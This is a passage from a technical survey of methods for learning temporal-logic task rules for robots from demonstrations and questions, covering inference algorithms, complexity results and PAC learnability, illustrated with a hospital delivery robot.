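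Shah and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated agent that visited five places. It had to visit three of them in a fixed order and could visit the other two at any time. With ten or more demonstrations, the true formula was among the five most probable under both priors that could express it. Inference took about 10 minutes with 5 demonstrations and 90 minutes with 50. In a simpler task with four places, they also tried a likelihood that gave no credit for extra clauses, and it favoured simple formulas that revealed little about the task.

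The second test used 71 recordings of people setting a dinner table with up to eight pieces while keeping their wrists away from a centrepiece. The dinner plate, small plate and bowl were sometimes stacked, so they had to be placed in that order. With the prior that allows separate sequences, the method found the true rule. With the branching prior and all 71 recordings, its best formula also required the fork to be placed before the spoon.

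Nobody had asked for that, but people had done it in 67 of the 71 recordings. If each of the four exceptions cancels four of the 67, 51 still support the extra clause. The likelihood was the same under both priors, so the demonstrations did not single out one formula, and the difference must have come from the priors or from the random sampling the program uses to search for formulas.

Shah and colleagues say that such extra orderings make the task more restrictive but do not cause incorrect behaviour. That is true while both pieces are available. If the forks are still in the dishwasher, a robot that follows the learned rule will wait for them before placing the spoons, and a person who reads the rule will think the order matters.

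### Comparing the demonstrator with chance

Shah and colleagues calculate their likelihood as if every clause would be satisfied by chance half the time. Some clauses are much harder to satisfy by accident, and a learner with a model of the robot's movements can calculate how much harder. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues base their score on this calculation in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*.

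Let r be the probability that a robot choosing actions at random satisfies the rule, and let q be the share of demonstrations that satisfy it. Under the principle of maximum entropy, the learner assumes nothing about the demonstrator beyond this success rate. A demonstration that satisfies the rule is then q/r times as probable as it would be under random actions, and one that breaks it is (1 − q)/(1 − r) times as probable. Multiplying these factors over N demonstrations and taking the logarithm gives the score

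N × [q ln(q/r) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − r))].

The learner discards any rule that the demonstrator satisfies less often than chance would. If all the demonstrations satisfy the rule, the score is simply N ln(1/r). The table gives scores for ten demonstrations. (The numbers are illustrative.)

| Rule | Chance of satisfying it at random | Demonstrations that satisfy it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| G ⊤ | 100% | 10 | 0 |
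| An easy rule | 50% | 10 | 6.9 |
| A hard rule | 1% | 10 | 46.1 |
| The hard rule, with one slip | 1% | 9 | 38.2 |
| The hard rule, plus "pass the trolley on the left" | 0.5% | 10 | 53.0 |

The hard rule scores 39 points more than the easy one, which makes it about 10¹⁷ times as probable. This is sensible because ten successes are unlikely to be an accident when chance succeeds once in a hundred attempts. One slip lowers the score by only 8 points, so the method tolerates mistakes. G ⊤ scores zero, so the learner can reject it without an example of bad behaviour.

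The last row shows that the score can favour a rule with an accidental detail. Suppose a trolley is parked in the corridor and all ten demonstrators happen to pass it on the left. A random robot that satisfies the hard rule passes on the left half the time, so adding this detail to the rule halves r and raises the score by 6.9. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues prove more generally that if several rules form a chain in which each permits everything the previous one does, and the same demonstrations satisfy them all, the strictest rule has the highest score. A rule that permitted only the ten recorded runs would score higher still, so the list of candidates has to leave such rules out.

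More demonstrations eliminate rules that fit only by chance. Suppose that 930 candidate rules have nothing to do with the task and that each demonstration has an even chance of satisfying any one of them. On average, about 29 of these rules will remain unbroken after five demonstrations, and about one after ten. But if people always pass on the left out of habit, more demonstrations make that habit look more like a rule. A fixed penalty of 10 points for the longer formula would exclude the trolley clause after 14 demonstrations but not after 15.

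Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues use the theorem to speed up the search, since the program only has to calculate r for the strictest rules that fit. They tested the method in a grid world where a robot already had the rule to avoid lava and reach a charging tile. Five demonstrations were meant to teach it that after stepping in water, it must visit a drying tile before charging. The program found exactly this requirement among 930 candidates in 95 seconds, calculating r for only 172 of them.

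The list of candidates included the correct rule from the start, and the program needed information in advance about which candidates imply which others. Roy and colleagues object that working out these implications could become a bottleneck for the full range of LTL formulas.

### From a surprising detour to a rule

Another limitation of the maximum-entropy score is that it is suitable only if the world is deterministic or the demonstrator commits to a whole plan in advance (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019, *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations*). Otherwise, its model of the demonstrator lets choices depend on events that haven't happened yet. In the paper's grid world, wind sometimes blows the robot off course, and that model would not predict that the robot corrects its route after slipping once.

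Their replacement calculates the value of each action by working backwards from the end of the run. A run that satisfies the rule is worth λ and one that breaks it is worth 0. An action's value is the average over its possible outcomes, and the demonstrator chooses actions with probabilities that rise exponentially with their values. λ therefore describes how reliably the demonstrator picks good actions. If λ = 3 and the demonstrator's last choice is between an action that satisfies the rule 98% of the time and one that never does, the demonstrator will choose the better action about 19 times as often as the other.

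The learner can therefore give credit for a failed attempt, as Kasenberg and Scheutz's action-based objective does. Unlike that objective, it also assigns probabilities to rules.

This gives a better way to score a candidate but not a way to find one. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Demonstration Informed Specification Search*, use the scores to guide the search. Their method, DISS, looks for a finite automaton instead of a formula and repeats four steps:

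1. Choose a small automaton that agrees with all the labelled runs collected so far. At the start there are none.
2. Calculate how surprising the demonstrations would be if this automaton were the demonstrator's rule, and find a point where a different set of options would make them less surprising.
3. Generate a plausible run that leaves the demonstrated path at that point, and reverse its label. If the automaton accepts the run, mark it as a failure, and otherwise mark it as a success.
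4. Add the run to the collection and go back to step 1.

Suppose the learner starts with the rule "avoid lava and reach the charger". In one demonstration, the robot slips into the water, visits the drying tile and then heads for the charger. The detour is surprising under this rule because the robot could have gone directly to the charger. DISS therefore labels the direct route as a negative example, although nobody demonstrated it, and the smallest automata that reject that route tend to require drying.

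The program scores each automaton by adding its size to a measure of how improbable it makes the demonstrations, and it keeps the automata with the lowest scores. It sometimes accepts a worse candidate or returns to an earlier one so that it can recover from a wrong guess about a label.

In one experiment, DISS already had the rule about lava and charging, saw a single unfinished demonstration, and found a probable automaton in fewer than six rounds. In the other, it started without any rule, saw two complete demonstrations, and learned both that wet robots must dry off and that lava is a dead end. DISS found better automata in fewer rounds than a program that tried automata in order of size, though the running times were close in the second experiment, at 542 seconds against 617.

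Both experiments used the same 8 × 8 grid and the same true rule, so they show little about how DISS would perform elsewhere. When two actions have the same effect, DISS may mark the demonstration itself as a failure. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues propose a modified version to prevent this.

The learned automata still differed from the true one in places. Some of these differences had no practical effect in that grid within the 15 steps the planner considered, so the demonstrations couldn't reveal them. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation. Two rules can lead to nearly the same behaviour in a workspace, for example if they differ only in whether the robot must avoid a kind of tile that isn't there. The learner then needs strong priors or other information to tell them apart.

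### Efficiency as evidence

DISS tolerates a clumsy demonstrator. In *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020) show that assuming a more skilled demonstrator gives the learner more information. They assume that the demonstrator satisfies the rule and keeps some quantity, such as path length, close to its minimum. Any excess that the demonstrator could easily have avoided then suggests a rule.

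Suppose a robot starts at one end of a straight corridor, with the ward door 10 metres along it and the dispenser at 20 metres. A nurse takes the robot past the ward to the dispenser, then back to the ward, which is 30 metres in total. If the order didn't matter, she could have stopped at the ward first and finished at the dispenser after 20 metres. The extra 10 metres suggest that the order matters. If the dispenser were 5 metres along instead, she would pass it on the way to the ward, and we couldn't tell from her route whether the order mattered.

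The program uses this reasoning to learn a formula's logical structure. It generates a formula and searches for a trajectory that satisfies it and is more efficient than the demonstration. Finding one is evidence that the formula permits too much, so the program uses that trajectory as a counterexample and tries again.

Chou and colleagues apply the same idea to the shapes of regions, such as a part of the floor that the robot has to avoid. This uses the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, which any locally optimal path has to meet under standard assumptions. For a cost c and a constraint g(x) ≤ 0, they include

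∇c(x) + λ∇g(x) = 0, λ ≥ 0 and λg(x) = 0.

Here λ measures how strongly the constraint opposes a reduction in cost. If the path doesn't touch the edge of a constraint, g(x) is below zero, so λ must be zero, and no small change to the path can reduce its cost. If a path bends where a straight line would be shorter, it must therefore touch the edge of a forbidden region at the bend. The program searches for regions that make all the demonstrations optimal in this sense, or as close to optimal as possible when people are only roughly efficient.

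Chou and colleagues applied the method to a simulated quadrotor and an arm with seven joints. In one task, the arm fills a cup, grasps it and delivers it without tilting it. They prove that, under assumptions they describe as mild, the method returns the shortest formula consistent with the demonstrations, if one exists. The demonstrator may have had a different formula in mind.

They also argue that tightness may not be the best criterion when demonstrators have a goal. If every nurse takes the shortest corridor, a learner that prefers tight rules may conclude that the robot has to use it, even though the nurses' preference for efficient routes would explain the choice without a rule. The maximum-entropy score from *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* has the same problem, because a robot moving at random would seldom take the shortest route.

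But people also make detours for reasons unrelated to the task. If the nurse walked past the ward because she was talking to a colleague, the method could wrongly infer a rule about order.

### Faulty recordings and changing surroundings

All these methods assume that the recorded propositions are correct. Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026), in *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, drop this assumption. The designer chooses a number k, and for each recorded run the program considers every version that differs from it in at most k true-or-false entries. The program then looks for the shortest formula that fits at least one version of each run, though the designer can allow the formula to fail on a given share of the runs. Unlike the methods above, this one uses bad runs as well as good ones.

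A two-step run with two propositions, a and b, has four entries, one for each proposition at each step. If only a is true at the first step and only b at the second, then for k = 1, where at most one entry may be wrong, there are five versions of the run: the original and one with each entry flipped. A hospital recording with nine steps and three propositions has 28 versions for k = 1 and 379 for k = 2.

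If the dispenser's sensor missed a visit, the recording appears to break the hospital rule, but one of its versions restores the missing entry and satisfies the rule. Fahim and colleagues report that their method recovered formulas closer to the true ones than existing methods did when the recordings contained errors. However, a nurse who skipped the dispenser produces the same recording as one whose visit the sensor missed, so this tolerance can also hide a real breach. The choice of k therefore has to reflect how often the sensors fail.

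The surroundings can also change while the robot works. In *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints*, Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues (2025) use the example of an underwater robot that has to visit a shipwreck and a school of fish, in either order, without touching coral reefs, even though the fish may move.

Watanabe and colleagues learn an automaton by merging states. The technique starts with an automaton that accepts only the recorded runs, then merges states that appear to play the same role so that it accepts new runs too. Merging can also make it accept runs it should reject. In the hospital run "corridor, dispenser, corridor, ward", the two visits to the corridor look alike, but an automaton that merges them also accepts "corridor, ward", which skips the dispenser. Watanabe and colleagues therefore let the designer supply a safety rule and enforce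 it throughout the learning, so the finished automaton never accepts a run that breaks the rule.

The automaton's transitions also have probabilities, which record the demonstrators' preferences. If most demonstrators visited the shipwreck first, runs in that order are more probable. A planner then treats the task as a game against the fish and looks for strategies that complete it however the fish move. When the demonstrators' preferred way uses more energy, the planner calculates the best available tradeoffs between preference and energy use, and a person can choose among them.

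This division of labour is practical because people can usually state the most serious prohibitions and demonstrate the rest. But somebody still has to write the part of the rule that matters most for safety. In the hospital, that part would be the ban on entering the ward undisinfected, which the demonstrations were supposed to teach.

### Asking the demonstrator

The nurse who went past the ward knows why she did it, so it would be easier to ask her. *Interactive Learning from Natural Language and Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic* (Mohammadinejad, Thomason and Deshmukh, 2022) presents DialogueSTL, an early system of this kind that combines a spoken or written instruction, a few demonstrations and questions to the user.

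Given the instruction "turn on the lamp and pick up the cube", the program splits it into phrases and matches them to propositions and logical operators. It then lists formulas that could express the instruction, which gives nine candidates. It asks whether the tasks have to happen in that order. If the user says yes, three candidates are left:

- The lamp is on and the robot holds the cube at the start.
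- The lamp is on at the start and the robot picks up the cube later.
- The robot turns on the lamp at some point and picks up the cube after that.

The program asks for details that the instruction leaves out, such as time limits, and then checks the candidates against the demonstrations. In the example it chose

F[0,15](lampOn ∧ F[0,10] holdingPurpleCube).

To get negative examples, DialogueSTL assumes that people don't demonstrate more than they need to. If half of the demonstration were enough, the user would have stopped there, so the program treats every shortened version as a failure.

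If the shortened hospital run "corridor, dispenser, corridor" is a failure, then G ⊤, F disinfect and X disinfect can't be the whole rule, because the run satisfies all three. F deliver and the full hospital rule both remain possible. Shortened runs can't distinguish between them, because the robot delivers only at the last step and so none of these runs includes a delivery. They help the learner find the goal but not the precautions the robot has to take on the way. In DialogueSTL, the instruction and the question about order have to supply those precautions.

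The part of the program that matched phrases to propositions used 81 example phrases, many written by GPT-3, for 15 propositions. It correctly matched 93% of the phrases held back for testing. Current language models could probably do this better, but they would still need the user to supply any missing details.

A more systematic approach is to choose questions that separate the remaining candidates. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, Roy and Huang (2026) have the learner list every formula up to a given size that is consistent with the answers so far. It takes the shortest as its current guess, picks another from the list and constructs a run that one accepts and the other rejects. The teacher only has to say whether that run is acceptable. The answer eliminates one of the two, along with every other formula that classifies the run incorrectly.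 If no such run exists, the two formulas are equivalent and the learner drops the one that isn't its current guess.

For example, a robot that picks up and delivers objects should deliver each one before picking up another:

G(pickup → X(¬pickup U deliver)).

At one stage the learner's guess required only that a delivery follow each pickup. It queried the teacher about a run with two pickups and then one delivery. The teacher rejected the run, which eliminated the guess. The learner found the correct formula after 16 queries with a hint in ordinary language, and after 20 without it.

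The learner identified all 36 target formulas when it compared its guess with every rival. After the teacher labelled ten runs at the start, it needed 6.2 questions on average, although there were sometimes millions of candidates. Roy and Huang also prove that the method succeeds if the true formula is among the candidates and the answers are correct. Correct hints reduced the number of questions by up to 16%. Wrong hints did no lasting harm if the learner used them only to decide which rivals to consider first.

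This method can resolve the ambiguity that no demonstration in the toy hospital could. It can query the nurse about whether "corridor, corridor, dispenser, corridor, ward" would be acceptable, even though that run can't happen there. If she says yes, that rules out X disinfect. Roy and Huang also tested a version that limits queries to runs that are possible in the robot's environment. It needed only 2.5 extra queries on average, but it treats rules as equivalent if they differ only in impossible runs. In the toy hospital, it would never distinguish F disinfect from X disinfect, and the difference would matter as soon as the robot moved to another building.

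The teacher in these experiments was a program that never made a mistake. A real nurse might overlook the second pickup in a list of events, and one wrong answer can permanently eliminate the true formula. The methods of Shah and colleagues and Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues tolerate some contradictory evidence. A version of this method for human teachers would need to do the same, perhaps by repeating important questions.

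### What the designer has to supply

Each method makes up for the missing information in a different way, so the practical choice depends on what the designer knows.

| Method | Propositions | Candidate rules | Model of how the robot moves | Assumption about the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian templates | supplied | three kinds of clause | not needed | usually satisfies the rule |
| Maximum entropy | supplied | a list, with known implications | needed | satisfies the rule at least as often as chance |
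| DISS | supplied | any finite automaton, preferably small | needed | tends to choose better actions |
| Near-optimality | number and type of shape supplied, exact regions learned | formulas, shortest first | needed | always satisfies the rule at close to the lowest cost |
| Tightness | supplied | automata or formulas up to a size limit | not needed | always satisfies the rule |
| DialogueSTL | supplied | formulas built from the instruction | not needed to find the rule | answers correctly and stops when the task is done |
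| Distinguishing queries | supplied | formulas up to a size limit | optional | answers every question correctly |

For a hospital, I would combine demonstrations with questions. Demonstrations are an easy way to exclude rules that are too strict, especially if they come from several buildings. Chou and colleagues show that their method can learn a shared task from demonstrations in different environments. Rules that are too permissive are harder to exclude without examples of failure, and it is safer to ask a nurse to reject an imagined failure than to demonstrate one.

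Questions can't make up for a missing proposition, though. Suppose nobody has defined one for the wet patch of floor that nurses avoid. If the learner describes a run as "corridor, dispenser, corridor, ward", the nurse can't tell whether the robot crosses the wet patch. She will probably assume that it doesn't and accept the run. The learner will then settle on a rule that fits all her answers but doesn't cover wet floors.

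## What does a more expressive rule language cost the learner?

Most of the methods for inferring rules keep the list of candidates short, either with templates or with a limit on the formula's size. A richer language would let the robot learn more kinds of rule, but it can make learning harder in four ways:

- A learner that infers the rule has more formulas to search.
- The formula may need a larger automaton to track progress on it.
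- A larger automaton gives the robot more combinations of location and progress to explore.
- The robot may never have enough experience to be sure that its behaviour satisfies the rule in the long run.

A short rule with a small automaton can still be hard to learn. The rule F deliver ("eventually deliver") has two symbols and a two-state automaton, but no fixed number of trials can guarantee that a robot will learn to satisfy it in an unknown building.

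### Searching for a formula

Suppose a learner has the three propositions *ward*, *disinfect* and *deliver*, four operators that take one argument (¬, X, F and G) and four that take two (∧, ∨, → and U). The size of a formula is its number of symbols, not counting brackets. The three propositions are the only formulas of size one, and putting each one-argument operator in front of each proposition gives the 12 formulas of size two. A formula of size three is either a one-argument operator followed by a formula of size two (4 × 12 = 48) or a two-argument operator between two propositions (4 × 3 × 3 = 36), so there are 84 in total. The same method gives the number of formulas at larger sizes.

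| Size | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formulas | 3 | 12 | 84 | 624 | 5,088 | 43,392 | 383,808 |

The hospital rule, (¬ward U disinfect) ∧ F deliver, has seven symbols. A program that tried every formula in order of size would test between 49,000 and 433,000 formulas before finding it. Adding the clause that makes the robot disinfect again after each visit brings the rule to 15 symbols. There are more than 20 trillion formulas of that size, even without counting those that use the clause's extra proposition and operator.

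Many of these formulas are redundant. For example, F F deliver means the same as F deliver. If two formulas are true at exactly the same steps of every recorded run, a program can also treat them as interchangeable and keep only one. In *LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover*, Bathie, Fijalkow and colleagues (2025) use this shortcut but report that listing every formula still becomes impractical not far beyond size 8. Longer recordings make the problem worse, because fewer formulas agree at every step and the program has to store more truth values for each.

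A better search algorithm is unlikely to avoid this growth in every case. *Learning Temporal Properties is NP-hard* (Bordais, Neider and Roy, 2023) proves that it is NP-hard to decide whether any LTL formula within a given size limit accepts every run in a set of good runs and rejects every run in a set of bad ones. A fast method that always solved this problem would therefore also solve many other problems for which nobody has found a fast method.

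Their proof turns a well-known logic puzzle into a learning problem. The puzzle is to decide whether some choice of true or false for each variable meets every condition in a list, where a condition might be "x₂ is true or x₃ is false". The learning problem has two propositions for each variable, one for "true" and one for "false". Each condition becomes a good run in which the propositions in it hold at every step. Each variable also gives a good run in which both of its propositions hold at every step. In the only bad run, no proposition ever holds.

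With m variables, the size limit is 2m − 1, just enough to join m propositions with "or". Such a formula must include one proposition for every variable, because otherwise it would reject that variable's run. It must also include at least one from every condition, so it amounts to a solution of the puzzle. The hard part of the proof is showing that no other formula within the limit can fit the runs unless the puzzle has a solution.

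Nothing changes in any of these runs, and the formula contains no temporal operators. The difficulty comes from choosing which facts to combine, so it would remain even if the language had no *until* or *eventually*.

Bordais, Neider and Roy (2024), in *The Complexity of Learning Temporal Properties*, found that fixing the number of two-argument operators in advance does help, because a program can then solve the LTL problem in polynomial time. The hospital rule has two such operators, so it has three places for propositions. With 100 propositions to choose from, there are a million ways to fill those places, which a computer can manage. The 15-symbol version has six places and a trillion ways to fill them.

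Restricting which operators a formula may contain helps less. In *Learning temporal formulas from examples is hard*, Mascle, Fijalkow and Lagarde (2023) studied languages without *until* or negation and found that the problem is already NP-complete with only F and ∧, which can express "visit the dispenser and later the ward". It is also NP-complete with X and either ∧ or ∨, and with G and ∨. The combinations that remain easy express very little. For example, F and ∨ can express hardly more than "reach one of these places".

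All these results concern the worst case and the smallest formula, so they don't rule out a program that usually finishes quickly or one that returns a slightly longer formula than necessary. For formulas built from X and ∧, Mascle and colleagues give a fast method that returns a formula at most three times the minimum size. Learning automata instead of formulas wouldn't avoid the difficulty, because finding the smallest automaton that fits a set of examples is also NP-hard. Earlier researchers proved that, unless P = NP, no fast method can always find an automaton within even a polynomial factor of the smallest size.

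Bathie and colleagues built Bolt, a practical program for learning LTL formulas over finite runs. It lists all formulas up to a chosen size and, if none fits, combines them using only "and" and "or". At that stage it needs to know only whether each formula accepts each run, not the formula's truth value at every step. In a sample of 780 tasks, this reduced the number of distinct formulas by a factor of 3.5 on average. Bolt then discards formulas that are no shorter than another and no better at classifying any run, and keeps only the most accurate combinations of each size. If it still finds no answer, it splits the examples into smaller groups and joins the solutions. It can therefore miss the shortest formula.

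| Comparison | Tasks | Solved by Bolt within 60 seconds | Solved by the other program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarlet, the leading program for ordinary processors | 15,595 | 92% | 74% |
| A program that runs on a graphics processor | 11,038 | 93% | 99% |

Bolt was more than 100 times faster than Scarlet on over 70% of the tasks. The second comparison leaves out 4,557 tasks because the graphics program couldn't handle runs of 64 steps or more. But Scarlet did better on rules that require visiting a set of places in any order, solving 1,304 of 1,800 tasks while Bolt solved 1,082.

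"Solved" here means the program found a formula that separates the good runs from the bad ones. Some tasks had only five runs of each kind, so the formula may not be the one that generated the runs. The programs also had bad runs to learn from, which robot demonstrations rarely provide.

### Translating the formula into an automaton

Suppose the robot has to visit ten wards in any order:

F ward₁ ∧ F ward₂ ∧ … ∧ F ward₁₀

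The automaton has to remember which wards the robot has already visited, and there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets. If the hospital specifies an order instead, the rule becomes

F(ward₁ ∧ F(ward₂ ∧ … ∧ F ward₁₀)).

The automaton then only has to track how far the robot has got, and eleven states are enough. Both formulas have 29 symbols, so a formula's length alone does not determine the size of its automaton.

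The worst case is much larger. Suppose the robot guards a door, and visitors register badges during the day, each with a five-digit binary code. In the evening the robot reads one badge, and the rule requires its code to match one registered earlier. An LTL formula can compare the codes digit by digit in fewer than 200 symbols. But there are 32 possible codes, and so 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible sets of registered codes. A deterministic automaton needs a separate state for each set, because any code might come up in the evening.

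With n digits there are 2^(2ⁿ) possible sets of codes, while the formula's length grows only as about n². A nondeterministic automaton can be much smaller because it can guess which registration will match and store only that code. But a robot that faces chance events cannot generally rely on such guesses, as with the rule FG charger.

Many common robot rules avoid this growth because the robot has to track only one fact or its place in a sequence. "Answer every call eventually" needs two states, one for when a call is waiting and one for when none is. "Answer every call within ten steps" needs about a dozen, because a single answer satisfies all the waiting calls and the automaton only has to track how long the oldest has waited. "Answer exactly ten steps after every call" needs more than 1,000, because the automaton has to record which of the last ten steps had a call. A designer who writes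 "exactly" when "within" would do makes the automaton about 80 times larger.

### Exploring the enlarged state space

In the 25-cell hospital grid, the rule about ten wards in any order gives up to 25 × 1,024 = 25,600 product states. The fixed-order version gives at most 275. With four actions in each cell, a learner that stores a separate estimate for every state and action needs up to 102,400 estimates for the first rule and 1,100 for the second.

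The counterfactual experiences of Toro Icarte and colleagues let the robot learn without trying every combination itself, but they require the computer to make up to 1,024 updates per move instead of 11.

If the rule is unknown, the learner may have to repeat such calculations for every candidate rule, as in Kasenberg and Scheutz's nine-hour CleaningWorld runs.

A smaller automaton can also lead to worse behaviour. A robot can visit ten wards in more than 3.6 million orders. A robot that may choose any of them can look for the shortest route, whereas a fixed order might send it back and forth across the building. A hospital that already knows a good order loses little by specifying it.

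### Estimating whether a long-run rule holds

The remaining difficulty arises even when the automaton is small. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) asked when a learner can guarantee a good result in advance. They used the "probably approximately correct" (PAC) standard, in which the designer chooses a tolerance ε and an acceptable risk of failure δ. After N steps, the learner must return a policy whose chance of satisfying the rule is within ε of the best possible, except with probability at most δ. N can depend on ε, δ and the number of states and actions, but not on the unknown transition probabilities.

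Suppose a robot starts in a lobby with two lifts. One leads to the ward, and the other to a basement from which there is no way out. At each step the robot waits beside one of the lifts, which opens with a chance of one in a million and takes the robot down or up. The robot doesn't know which lift is which, and its rule is F ward. During training, somebody can return it to the lobby. (This is a hospital version of an example from Yang and colleagues, with illustrative numbers.)

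The best policy is to wait beside the correct lift for as long as it takes, which satisfies the rule with probability 1. After 100,000 steps of training, the chance that neither lift has opened is

(1 − 0.000001)^100,000 ≈ 0.905.

If a lift has opened, the robot knows which one to use; otherwise, it has learned nothing and can only guess. Its overall chance of choosing correctly is therefore 0.095 + 0.905/2, or about 55%.

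Yang and colleagues prove that if each lift opens with probability p, the learner needs at least

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

steps. For a 90% chance of choosing correctly, that means about 1.6 million steps in this lobby. A simulator could easily run that many, but the robot doesn't know p. If the lifts opened once in a billion steps, it would need 1.6 billion, and a robot that has seen nothing for 1.6 million steps can't tell which kind of lobby it is in. For any N, there is a lobby where N steps are not enough.

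The same lobby causes the same problem for G ¬basement, the rule that the robot must never enter the basement. The theorem covers every LTL rule except those for which some fixed number of steps always settles whether a run satisfies the rule. For every rule it covers, a robot can repeat some loop any number of times and still change the answer by what it does afterwards. Yang and colleagues turn that loop into a version of the lobby. They also prove that all the exceptions are learnable with a PAC guarantee. The hospital rule is not an exception, because it sets no deadline for the delivery.

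They also tested existing learning algorithms on the two-action problem, with p between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000. As p fell, the number of steps needed for a 90% chance of learning a near-optimal policy rose steeply, as the theorem predicts.

The theorem concerns guarantees that hold in every possible environment, so it doesn't mean that robots usually fail to learn such rules. If the lifts opened once in ten steps, about 16 steps would be enough for a 90% chance of choosing correctly. The problem isn't specific to logic, since learners that maximise long-run average reward also have no such guarantee without further assumptions. A planner that already knows the transition probabilities doesn't have to estimate them.

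### What each way around the limit gives up

If every run ends after a fixed number of steps, the learner can have a guarantee. Suppose runs in the lobby end after 1,000 steps. Even the correct lift will then open in only about one run in 1,000, so the best policy succeeds about 0.1% of the time and every other policy is within about 0.1 percentage points of it. An event too rare for the robot to learn about therefore makes little difference to its score. The guarantee depends on the fixed length, because if a run can last any finite number of steps, the robot may still have to wait a million steps for the lift.

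A rule about finite runs doesn't constrain what happens after a run ends. Suppose the hospital treats each shift as a run, and the robot has a 0.1% chance of entering the ward undisinfected during a shift. Over 1,000 shifts, the chance of at least one breach is 63%. Some formulas also change meaning on finite runs. GF charger (keep returning) and FG charger (eventually stay) both mean only that the robot is on the charger at the last step, so neither can describe a patrol.

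Deadlines also make a guarantee possible, provided every *eventually*, *always* and *until* has one. The designer then cannot require a delivery without setting a time limit, or forbid something for ever. A delivery that is one second late counts as a failure, just as no delivery would.

Deadlines can also make formulas and automata larger. Yang and colleagues point out that in plain LTL, "a holds for 100 steps" becomes a chain of 100 conditions, a ∧ Xa ∧ XXa and so on. A language with time intervals shortens this to G[0,99] a, but an automaton still has to count the steps. If the hospital robot takes one step a second and has 15 minutes to deliver, its automaton grows from 4 states to about 1,800.

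Discounting again sets a point after which almost nothing matters. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a reward of 1 for reaching the ward, waiting beside the correct lift is worth only about 0.0001, and every policy's value is within that amount of the best. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) states a more general result in its title. Roughly, an objective is computably continuous if one can calculate the number of steps after which the rest of the run hardly matters.

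Discounting weakens the meaning of *always*. In geometric LTL, which Littman and colleagues proposed in 2017, each temporal operator has a random expiry time. If G ¬basement has a 1 in 1,000 chance of expiring at each step, the chance that it still applies after 10,000 steps is about 1 in 22,000. Entering the basement at that point would carry almost no penalty. Eventual discounting brings the original problem back, because reaching the ward after a million steps again counts in full.

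Several other methods discount the rule so that the learned policy becomes optimal for the true LTL rule as the settings approach a limit. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* describes this limit as unreachable and the discounted rules as proxies. For two of the methods, some setting short of the limit is good enough, but Yang and colleagues note that that setting depends on the transition probabilities, which the robot doesn't know.

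Restricting the language to rules that a finite run can satisfy makes the automaton simpler but doesn't give a guarantee. F ward, the rule that fails in the lobby, is one of the simplest of these. For such rules, Ashok and colleagues developed a method in 2019 that runs within a time budget and then reports the tolerance ε it has achieved. This can be useful, but ε may be 1, in which case there is no guarantee.

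A designer who wants to keep the whole of LTL can instead assume a minimum probability for every possible event in the building. Brázdil and colleagues showed in 2014 that a learner can have a PAC guarantee if it is given the smallest transition probability. If every possible event in the lobby has a chance of at least one in a million, the robot can calculate how long it has to train. But it can't check the assumption from its own experience, because an event missing from its data may be impossible or just very rare. In a hospital, people are also least likely to know the probability of rare events, such as a door lock failing.

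A deadline on the hospital robot's delivery is a minor restriction, since patients need their medicine at a particular time anyway. But the ban on entering undisinfected has no natural end, so a guarantee for each shift is useful only if the hospital also works out the risk over many shifts.

### Why rule languages do not form a single scale

An automaton can express some simple rules that LTL cannot, such as "a nurse must check every second delivery and may check others too". The automaton for this rule needs three states: "the next delivery may go unchecked", "the next delivery needs a check" and "violated".

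If each step of the run is one delivery, the following LTL formula looks like a translation:

X checked ∧ G(checked → XX checked).

The formula requires the nurse to check the second delivery, the fourth, the sixth and so on. But if she checks the first delivery, it also requires her to check every later odd-numbered one.

No other formula that uses only *checked* would work. Consider runs in which the nurse checks n deliveries, skips one and then checks all the rest. These runs are acceptable if n is even and unacceptable if n is odd. An LTL formula with k "next" operators has the same truth value for every n greater than k, so it is wrong about half of those runs. LTL can specify particular deliveries, such as the second or the fourth, but it cannot track indefinitely whether a delivery's position is odd or even.

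Over finite runs, finite automata can express everything LTL can and more, but they are not always the better choice. The automaton for visiting ten wards in any order needs 1,024 states, while the LTL formula needs 29 symbols. Automata are easier for a program to compare, however. Roy and colleagues point out that checking whether one rule permits everything another does is inherently harder for LTL formulas, which is why their method for LTL needs generated counterexamples.

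Other languages add different things to LTL and have different costs.

| Language | What it adds | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Metric temporal logic (MTL) | explicit time intervals | larger automata when the intervals are long |
| Signal temporal logic (STL) | time intervals, measured quantities and margins | verification and planning are undecidable in general |
| Computation tree logic (CTL) | statements about what the robot could do next | examples must show the possible alternatives as well as what happened |

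"Undecidable" means that no program can give a correct answer in every case. Tumova and colleagues explain that problems in STL are undecidable because its signals vary continuously, whereas the corresponding problems in LTL are generally decidable. They describe MTL as a compromise that keeps time intervals but replaces measured thresholds with true-or-false propositions. The limit on STL matters less in practice than it sounds, because a program can calculate the robustness of any recorded trajectory with a finite number of readings.

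CTL can express that the robot is always *able* to get back to its charger, even if it never goes. LTL can't express this, because an LTL formula is evaluated on one run at a time. But LTL can express that on every run the robot eventually stays on its charger for good, written FG charger, and CTL can't, so neither language includes the other.

CTL is also harder to learn. A recorded demonstration is not enough, because it shows what the robot did but not what else it could have done. Fixing the number of two-argument operators makes the LTL search easy, but Bordais and colleagues prove that the CTL problem remains NP-complete under the same limit if formulas may use "next".

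A designer can sometimes get the benefits of a richer language by adding a proposition instead. If the robot counts its deliveries and the labelling function marks every second one as *even*, the nurse's rule becomes G(even → checked), which has four symbols and is easy to learn. The counting now happens in the labelling function, so someone who reads only the formula can't tell whether the robot counts correctly.

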